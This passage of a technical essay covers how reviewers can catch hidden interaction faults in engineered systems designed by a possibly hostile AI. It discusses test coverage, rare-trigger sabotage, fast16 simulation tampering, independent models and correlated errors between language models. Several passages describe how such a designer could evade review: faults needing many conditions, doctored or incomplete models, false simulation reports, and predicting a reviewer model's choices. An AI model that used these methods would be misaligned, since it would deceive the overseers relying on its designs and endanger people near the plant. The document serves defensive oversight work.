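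| What the search rewarded | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Running every branch of the deciding component | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus coming close to breaking a safety requirement | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these, plus one feature overriding another unsafely | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three searches ran every branch of the deciding component, so a test team that measured only code coverage would have rated them equally. Yet the best search found four times as many failures as the worst on one system and almost 15 times as many on the other. The researchers showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers had not known about them, agreed that interactions had caused all four, and could see how to change the rules. Two years later, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) described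 a program that repaired such failures in two industrial systems in less than 16 hours.

The searches stopped finding much after about ten hours, but that does not show how many failures were left. The engineers confirmed the failures from simulations, not road tests. Even so, the result is good evidence that interaction faults can remain after competent engineers have looked for them, and that a search aimed at interactions finds more of them.

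Interactions between whole vehicles cause similar problems. Most tests of self-driving software put one self-driving car among vehicles that follow simple scripts. In an example from *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), a self-driving car avoids a scripted vehicle, but two self-driving cars with the same starting points and destinations collide because each reacts to the other, even though both would pass if tested one at a time.

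Their search rewards scenarios in which cars change their plans in many different ways because of other cars, traffic lights or signs. It also favors scenarios with few cars, which are easier for engineers to understand. On Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, it produced 53 collisions, 14 of them distinct in point of impact, speed or angle. DoppelTest, an earlier method that also uses several self-driving cars, produced 30 collisions from a similar number of interactions, only four of them distinct. DoppelTest searches directly for violations and can keep finding the same one. The Apollo comparison used a single street layout, but it suggests that reviewers should look for unusual interactions as well as near misses.

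Nobody planted these faults, and a planted one could be harder to find because the search relies on danger increasing gradually. In the earlier example of two machines that are unsafe only when their speeds match, settings of 499 and 500 look as safe as 1 and 900, so the search does no better than random testing. In a real building, the floor would probably start to shake more before the speeds matched, so a model that calculates the vibration would help the search, unlike one that only checks whether the speeds are equal.

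### How many combinations the tests cover

A system with 20 conditions, each either present or absent, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Cavaleri and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for each scenario on highways and suburban roads. At that speed, one computer would take about a year to try every combination.

Combinatorial testing needs far fewer runs, because it covers every combination of a few conditions at a time. For example, four tests are enough to cover all pairs of three conditions:

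| Test | Pump slow | Valve worn | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns together contain all four combinations of yes and no. A hazard that needs a slow pump and a worn valve appears in the fourth test, but one that needs all three conditions does not appear in any test.

Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a table as covering all groups of t conditions if every choice of t columns contains every possible combination of values. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) gives a known formula for pairs of two-valued conditions. N tests are enough for k conditions if k is at most the number of ways to choose ⌈N/2⌉ items from N − 1, where the brackets mean rounding up. This number is 15 for seven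 tests and 35 for eight, so 20 conditions need eight tests, which cover all 760 pairs of values.

Testing every group of three among 20 conditions takes a minimum of 18 tests. Mathematicians had known for decades that 18 were enough, but Hiess and Kampel were the first to prove that 17 are too few. Part of their proof took a computer almost 512 days. Engineers do not need the exact minimum, but these numbers show how few tests are needed to cover small groups of conditions.

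Most honest mistakes also involve only a few factors. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures require three or more. NIST reports no failure that required more than six. It therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but warns that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

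*Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, an older summary by Kuhn, covers six studies of systems that include medical devices, web browsers, network security and a NASA database. In each study, the largest number of factors involved in a single failure was between four and six. Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive". The errors occurred naturally in five of the studies, but researchers planted them in the sixth, which tested an aircraft collision avoidance module.

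The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of conditions, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the size of the groups. Doubling the conditions from 20 to 40 requires only about 23 percent more tests, but going from two values to four multiplies the tests for groups of six by 64. Engineers therefore have to reduce a continuous quantity such as temperature to a few values. If they choose 20, 40 and 60 °C, the tests will miss a hazard that exists only between 41 and 43 °C.

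### Why data on honest faults do not limit a saboteur

Unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, a saboteur can choose a fault that is hard to find. A saboteur who knows that the test team covers groups of six conditions can make the fault require a seventh. The next table shows the probability that 10,000 random tests of the 20-condition system include a particular combination at least once.

| Conditions that must all be right | Share of tests that meet them | Chance of at least one in 10,000 tests |
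|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 | practically certain |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 91% |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1% |

A test programme that is more than adequate for finding honest mistakes can therefore have almost no chance of activating a trigger that depends on all 20 conditions. Even 700,000 random tests would have only about a 50% chance of activating it.

The data on accidental faults may also depend on how much testing the software has already had. Slides published by NASA (2012) compare programs with tens to hundreds of millions of users and raise the question of whether the remaining failures involve more factors once people have removed the simple ones. If so, the limit of six factors partly reflects which faults earlier tests had caught, and a fault chosen to survive testing need not stay within that limit.

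Researchers who study hardware Trojans already assume that the trigger is deliberately rare. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that Trojan designers can combine several rare signals over several steps. It adds that formal verification does not have this difficulty.

Testers can improve their chances by aiming at rare events. *COVERT* (2026) ran test programs on an open-source processor containing triggers that required a sequence of such events. The tests activated about 60 percent of the triggers in the module that fetches instructions and nearly all of those in the modules that decode them and do arithmetic. The researchers built the triggers themselves, and a hostile designer might build ones that are harder to activate.

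A rare trigger is also a problem for the saboteur. If the 20 conditions changed at random every hour, one particular combination would occur about once in 120 years at a single plant. A saboteur who wants the trigger to occur must be able to cause the conditions, or must choose ones that occur together in service but not in tests, like those behind the failed Mercury-Redstone launch. Engineers should therefore give extra tests to situations that occur in real operation but that ordinary testing tends to skip, such as cold starts, maintenance, loss of power and changes of operating mode. Rarity gives less protection when many plants share the same design. With 1,000 identical plants, the same combination would occur somewhere about every six weeks.

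### What the models leave out

Running more simulations does not help if the models lack the link that creates the hazard. In the cooling loop, a modeller might save effort by giving the water and the equipment a single temperature. The pump controller would then read 30 °C instead of 18 °C, the pump would stay at full flow, and the valve would remain open. Every run that starts like the one above would end safely, because the model would omit the temperature difference that makes the sensor misleading.

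Gomes and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulation can be wrong. A model is valid if it behaves like the real system under stated assumptions, and a simulator is accurate if it solves the model's equations correctly. An accurate simulation of an invalid model produces results that are precise and repeatable but wrong. Their example is a spring, for which the usual law holds only for small deformations. A saboteur could exploit this by choosing a combination of changes that pushes a part outside its model's valid range.

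Honest engineers make such omissions too. A simulation of Mars Polar Lander's legs with ideal sensors would have ended in a safe landing every time, and Boeing's engineering simulator left out the forces on the manual trim wheel.

The interval between exchanges can also hide a fault. One leg in the later tests gave a false signal lasting 12 milliseconds. If the orchestrator passed on the sensor's value only every 100 milliseconds, it would miss a signal that short 88 percent of the time. Engineers can shorten the interval, which slows the simulation, or have the sensor model send an event whenever its value changes.

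Surrogate models raise a related difficulty, because engineers typically fit these fast approximations to the results of a slower simulation. Suppose they fit a surrogate to 2,000 runs of the two machines, each of which has 1,000 possible speeds. On average, the speeds would match in only two of those runs, and the surrogate might smooth those results away as noise. Engineers can still use a surrogate to decide where to look, but they should repeat the important runs with the full model, including some that the surrogate rates as safe.

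### Models from the designer under review

Co-simulation normally relies on each team to model its own part. This works well when the teams are honest, since the people who built a pump know most about it. If one AI system designs every part and supplies every model, the simulation will omit whatever that system left out of the models, by mistake or on purpose. The orchestrator cannot reveal the omission because it only passes on values the models provide.

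An integrator who cannot see inside a supplier's black-box model can still give it extreme inputs and compare it with the real part, but cannot tell which effects it leaves out. A hostile designer could also supply a model that performs better than the part, for example one in which the valve opens in 0.2 seconds when the real valve takes 0.9. Timing the real valve would expose this. An omitted coupling is harder to find because the tester first has to think of measuring it.

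Reviewers can reduce their dependence on the designer by building their own models from the drawings, the software that will run, and measurements of delivered parts. Two honest modellers may still leave out the same obscure effect, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement is more useful because it points to an assumption they can test.

### Fast16: sabotage of the calculations themselves

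Even a good model gives wrong answers if somebody has tampered with the program that solves it. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described malware it had identified, called fast16, whose main components date from 2005. Its report, *fast16* (2026), says the malware altered certain high-precision calculation programs as a computer loaded them, so that they produced small but systematic errors. The malware could also copy itself to other machines on the same network.

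SentinelOne concluded that checking the calculations on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage. But a colleague might have repeated the calculation on another affected machine, got the same wrong answer, and taken it as confirmation.

SentinelOne at first named three engineering programs as likely targets of the Fast16 malware. Symantec later confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). Only LS-DYNA was on SentinelOne's list. Both programs can simulate crashes and explosions. Fast16 interfered only with full-scale simulations of high explosives under conditions typical of nuclear weapons research, so an engineer who tried either program on a simpler problem would have seen nothing wrong.

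Symantec's researchers also found rules for up to ten versions of the software, and some rules for an older version seem to have come after those for a newer one. They suggest that users may have noticed odd results and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. Though speculative, this possibility is a good reason not to treat two versions of one program as independent.

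Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks a state almost certainly built the malware, probably the United States, and believes it was deployed against Iran. SentinelOne is more cautious about its origin, and points to a reference in leaked material associated with the US National Security Agency. None of these accounts identifies a design that failed because of fast16, so fast16 is firm evidence that somebody built a tool for this kind of sabotage, but not that the sabotage worked. One component had been in a public malware collection for nearly ten years, where almost no security product detected it.

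Fast16 came from outsiders, but a designer who runs the official simulations can take the easier route of reporting false results. A reviewer may be unable to tell from the output alone that anything is wrong, as with the random numbers from Juniper's firewalls. But unlike a random number, a simulation has a correct result that someone else can calculate.

### What makes a simulation count as evidence

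A reviewer can conclude little from a report that no limit was exceeded in 10,000 runs without knowing who chose the limits, the situations and the models. People independent of the designer should set the limits, as with those in an ICD. They should also direct the search and keep the complete list of runs, including failed and interrupted ones, because a designer who submits only successful runs can make almost any system look safe. Planting a known interaction fault in a copy of the models would test whether the search can detect at least that kind of fault.

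Building every model twice would be expensive, so reviewers can start with the parts that affect the worst hazards and use the designer's models for the rest, if they vary those models' outputs over a wide range. In the cooling loop, they might build their own models of the equipment, water and sensor, and assume that the pump can deliver any flow from zero to full. If the equipment stays below 60 °C across that range, the designer's pump model matters much less.

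Physical tests show whether the models are valid. The reviewers should record a prediction before they measure anything, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the result. For instance, they could run the equipment with the valve closed at 225 watts, a tenth of its normal power. The model predicts a rise of 3 °C in ten minutes, which is slow enough to be safe. A measured rise of 5 °C in that time would mean that heat is arriving from somewhere else or that the equipment stores less heat than the model assumes. Such a test can reveal a coupling that nobody had thought to list. The result is weaker evidence about full power, where other effects may appear, so some tests should go as close to the real operating limits as safety allows.

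If two programs solve the same equations and disagree, one has a numerical error or somebody has altered it. The model may still lack a coupling even when they agree, because both programs received the same equations. Fast16 targeted two different simulation programs, so running both on one network would not have made them safely independent. The second calculation should use a program with a separate origin, on a computer that has never shared a network with the first. An engineer can also check the result by hand. Dividing 2.25 kW by 45 kJ per degree shows that the uncooled equipment must warm by 0.05 °C a second, so the engineer can question any program that gives half that rate.

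The plant also needs monitoring after commissioning, because no test programme covers every combination of conditions that may arise over years of operation. A digital twin can compare the plant's expected behaviour with its sensor readings. In the cooling loop, the sensor's reading of 18 °C looks normal, but a twin that also receives the equipment's power use and the flow would calculate that the equipment is heating up. It could raise an alarm within a minute or so, when the equipment has warmed by only about 3 °C. This requires the plant to have those other measurements, and someone other than the designer should decide where the sensors go.

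If a digital twin's software keeps adjusting the model to match the latest readings, it may gradually build a fault into the model as if it were normal wear. Engineers can keep a copy of the model as it was at commissioning, compare the plant with both versions, and require an explanation when the two versions diverge.

Monitoring is useful only if there is time to act on it. In the cooling loop, the temperature takes about ten minutes to reach its limit after the valve closes, which is enough time for an operator to cut the power. The vessel in the controller and valve example allows 1.2 seconds, so an operator could not respond to an alarm in time, and the plant would need a relief valve that works without the controller.

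## Designing interfaces that leave less room for hidden interactions

A relief valve can protect a vessel even if nobody has found the flaw that makes the pressure rise. Designers can also remove some of the ways parts affect each other, so reviewers have fewer combinations to search. All these measures cost money or reduce performance, and most stop only some kinds of distributed flaw.

### Fewer connections and fewer settings

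Engineers can start by removing connections and options that nobody needs. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022), NIST's guidance on secure design, recommends simple, well-defined interfaces under its principle of "clear abstractions". It also advises against keeping unused interfaces and against functions that do different things depending on how another part uses them. Juniper's ScreenOS had a similar weakness, because two random number generators shared one storage area.

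Cutting the number of settings can help even more. Two machines with 1,000 speeds each can run in a million combinations. With four speeds each, there are only 16, so engineers can run them all and find any that shake the floor. The drawback is that the machines run less efficiently. Suppose the speeds are 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, and a machine always runs at the lowest one that meets demand. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, the machine runs about 25 percent faster than necessary on average.

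A project can also require every module to meet the rule drawn from the Juniper case, local auditability, before accepting it. One way to test this is to give a reader only the module, ask what it will do with certain inputs, and compare the answer with what the running system does. A reader of ScreenOS 6.2 would probably have predicted that the masking loop runs four times, and a trace would have shown that it never ran.

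Locally auditable modules may run more slowly because they copy data instead of sharing it. They also take longer to write, although an AI designer can rewrite a module with little effort. Requiring local auditability exposes hidden shared state, but it doesn't prevent two openly documented delays from being unsafe together.

### Partitions

On many modern aircraft, several functions share one computer. In this arrangement, called integrated modular avionics, the operating system gives each function its own memory and a fixed time slot. The hardware blocks each function from writing to another's memory, and the operating system interrupts a function when its slot ends, even if it hasn't finished.

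Partitioning prevents one program from corrupting another's memory or using up its processor time. Reviewers can then concentrate on the partitioning software instead of checking all 190 pairs among 20 functions for such effects. But a partition lets permitted messages through, so it would not have stopped the false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander. Functions on different cores of the same processor may also slow each other down if they share a connection to memory.

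Fixed slots waste processor time and add delay. Suppose a function has a 10-millisecond slot in every 50 milliseconds but usually needs only 4, with the rest reserved for its worst case. Then 60 percent of the slot normally goes unused, and a signal that arrives just after the slot ends has to wait 40 milliseconds. If the function is the vessel's controller, that wait adds to its delay, so the partition removes one interaction but makes another slightly worse.

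Engineers can separate physical parts with distance, insulation, fire barriers and independent power supplies. In the aircraft whose battery fault cut power to the smoke valves, a separate supply for the valves' control system would have removed that link. Insulation and distance usually only weaken a coupling, and vibration can still travel through a shared building. Separation takes up space and needs more cable, and in an aircraft the added weight increases fuel use. But an inspector can check the separation in the finished plant without relying on the designer's documents.

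### Physical limits from another designer

Relief valves, mechanical stops and hard-wired trips act on the dangerous quantity itself, so they work whether the cause is a pair of delays, a broken sensor or a combination nobody thought of. A relief valve has a spring that holds it shut until the pressure passes a set value. A mechanical stop blocks a moving part from going too far. A hard-wired trip is a circuit that cuts the power, without software, when a sensor reading reaches a limit. Ross and colleagues recommend that protective mechanisms take adversaries into account without depending on detailed knowledge of their methods.

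They also quote an older report that sets three requirements for a security mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, it always operates, and engineers can verify that it works. A relief valve can meet all three if its adjusting screw is sealed, no other valve can cut it off from the vessel, and engineers test it on a bench.

A different designer has to set the limit, because whoever planted the flaw could also weaken the protection. The first designer could make the relief valve part of the flaw by setting its opening pressure too high, and explain that this avoids unnecessary openings, which is a legitimate concern. The second designer should work from the vessel's measured strength and the fastest possible inflow, without using the first designer's calculations.

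The US programme on Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) takes a similar approach to energy systems. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* (August 2023) tells engineers to consider what a sophisticated attacker could achieve and then change the design to limit or eliminate the consequences. CIE's 12 principles include design simplification, layered defences and interdependency evaluation, according to a workbook from Idaho National Laboratory (2024).

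The programme has since adapted the approach for other users. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (November 2025) is for energy offices and utility regulators. *Cyber-Informed Engineering* (2026), from NLR, another national laboratory, is for organisations that write standards. CIE mainly addresses cyberattacks and failures of digital equipment, so anyone who uses it against a hostile designer should add the rule that someone other than that designer designs the limits.

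### The vessel with a relief valve

In the earlier example, a vessel is safe if its controller and control valve together take at most 1.2 seconds to respond to rising pressure. Suppose the vessel normally holds 10 bar and can withstand 16. During a surge, incoming gas raises the pressure by 5 bar a second until the valve opens, so the pressure reaches 16 bar after 1.2 seconds. If the controller and the valve each take 0.9 seconds, the pressure reaches 19 bar and the vessel bursts.

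Another designer now adds a relief valve that starts to open at 14 bar. It is fully open 0.2 seconds later and can then release gas as fast as it enters. If we ignore any gas that escapes while the relief valve is opening, the pressure reaches 14 bar after 0.8 seconds and 15 bar after 1.0, and then stops rising.

| Rise in pressure | Total delay | Peak without relief valve | Peak with relief valve |
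|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bar a second | 0.7 s | 13.5 bar | 13.5 bar |
| 5 bar a second | 1.1 s | 15.5 bar | 15 bar |
| 5 bar a second | 1.8 s | 19 bar | 15 bar |
| 10 bar a second | 1.8 s | 28 bar | 22 bar |

In the first three rows, the relief valve keeps the vessel safe however long the controller and the control valve take. The safety case now depends on the assumption that gas never enters faster than the relief valve can release it, instead of on those delays. In the last row, gas enters twice as fast. The pressure reaches 16 bar just as the relief valve finishes opening, and keeps rising because the valve can release only half of the inflow.

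A hostile designer who also chose the supply pipe could therefore defeat the relief valve by making the pipe too wide. The second designer can prevent this by fitting a plate inside the pipe with a small hole in the plate, which limits the flow whatever the pipe's diameter. The safety case is also valid only if the vessel can withstand 16 bar, nothing blocks the relief valve's outlet, and the valve opens when it should.

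Suppose the relief valve fails to open one time in 100, and the plant has ten surges a year. If a designer has planted a total delay of 1.8 seconds, the vessel will burst about once every ten years. But if engineers treat the valve's first opening as a sign of a fault, they can measure the delay in the two parts and correct it, which reduces the chance of a burst to about 1 in 100. Ross and colleagues warn that poorly designed layers of defence can conceal a dangerous condition from the people running the system, as a relief valve would if its openings weren't recorded.

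The relief valve's opening is a clear warning only if the total delay normally stays below 0.8 seconds. If each delay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 second, this rule excludes 36 percent of all combinations even though they would be safe without the valve. The plant also has to pay for the valve, its regular tests and any production lost when it opens. If the valve vents hot gas onto a walkway, it moves the risk to the people there. Ross and colleagues quote a half-joking comparison of risk to a balloon that bulges elsewhere when squeezed.

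### Redesigning one side of an interface

Reviewers can also discard one part and ask someone else to redesign it from its ICD and the system's safety requirements. The second designer should not see the original part, because copying it could reproduce the flaw.

Independent redesign works well against a flaw that needs an exact match, such as two machines set to the same speed, because a new random value will rarely match. It works badly when the ICD allows a wide range of unsafe values. For example, if the controller takes 0.9 seconds, most of the valves that the ICD permits would still make the vessel unsafe.

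Redesigning a subsystem costs about as much as the original did, plus new tests, so most projects could afford to redesign only a few. If a flaw is split between two of ten subsystems, and reviewers pick one subsystem at random to redesign after the original design is finished, they have a 20 percent chance of replacing a flawed one. If they pick two, the chance of replacing at least one of the flawed subsystems is 38 percent.

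Chip designers can use a similar idea from the start. Hardware Trojan researchers have proposed that blocks which pass data directly to each other should come from different suppliers. A single supplier then can't easily put a trigger in one block and the harmful function in the next, because two would have to collude. If three blocks all exchange data with each other, the buyer needs three suppliers.

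This rule makes coordination harder but does not rule it out, because a signal may pass from one sabotaged block to another through an untampered block. It also does nothing against a Trojan contained entirely within one block, and it fails if two suppliers secretly use the same subcontractor or AI model. The buyer pays for more licences and integration work, and may have to accept a slower block because the best supplier already supplies the neighbouring one.

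### Do separate designers make separate mistakes?

Two designers may make the same mistake without colluding. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested how often this happens. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same anti-missile program without discussing it. Once each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on the same million inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested version.

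Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Four of the students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds numbers. Three points on a line can form an angle of zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. One explanation they considered is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They stressed that the result came from one fairly small program and did not show that multiple versions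 are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Of 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 passed the first tests. There were 429 inputs on which at least two of these programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. In most of the faulty programs, the agents had used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the specification required. Changing the agent or the language did not eliminate the shared failures.

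Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Running three versions takes about three times the computing, and the vote cannot correct a mistake that two of them share.

Some systems need only two versions because they can stop safely when the versions disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which the signals turned red if two programs gave different results. A flaw planted in one program would delay the trains, unless the other program made the same error. A cooling system may have no such safe state, because shutting it down can be dangerous.

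Tests also cannot show that shared failures are rare enough for the most critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at very high reliability. The FAA's target for catastrophic failures is on the scale of one in a billion hours, and observing a system for that long would take about 114,000 years, or 114 years with 1,000 copies.

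### Correlated errors between AI models

An organisation might have one company's AI model design a part and another company's model review or redesign it, but evidence on shared mistakes suggests that the two models would be less independent than their different makers imply. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

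Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The three models were right about 92 percent of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

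n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

A group of six leading models was equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker models raised that number to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven.

These tests used questions with known answers, and errors in engineering design may be more or less correlated than errors on those questions. An organisation can measure the correlation by giving the candidate models the same design tasks with known faults, which is better than relying on which company made each model. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement. The largest improvement came from the pairing whose errors overlapped least, though the study compared only six arrangements.

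Reviewers can investigate a well-supported objection even if only one model raises it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) counted an error in a research paper as caught if any of several leading models found it, and together they caught 91 of 100 planted errors. The drawback is that someone has to check every objection, including the false ones.

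A hostile AI designer can also exploit similarity between models. If it can predict which of 1,000 speeds a similar model will choose for one machine, it can set the other machine to match. If it guessed correctly 20 percent of the time (an invented figure), the dangerous match would be 200 times as likely as if the speed were chosen at random. Engineers should therefore draw such free values at random instead of asking a second model to pick them.

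A second design is more independent of the first if it works on a different principle than if it only comes from a different designer. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. For example, a programming error in the vessel's controller cannot affect the spring in its relief valve. The controller and valve may still depend on the same figure for the vessel's strength, so engineers should confirm that figure with a pressure test.
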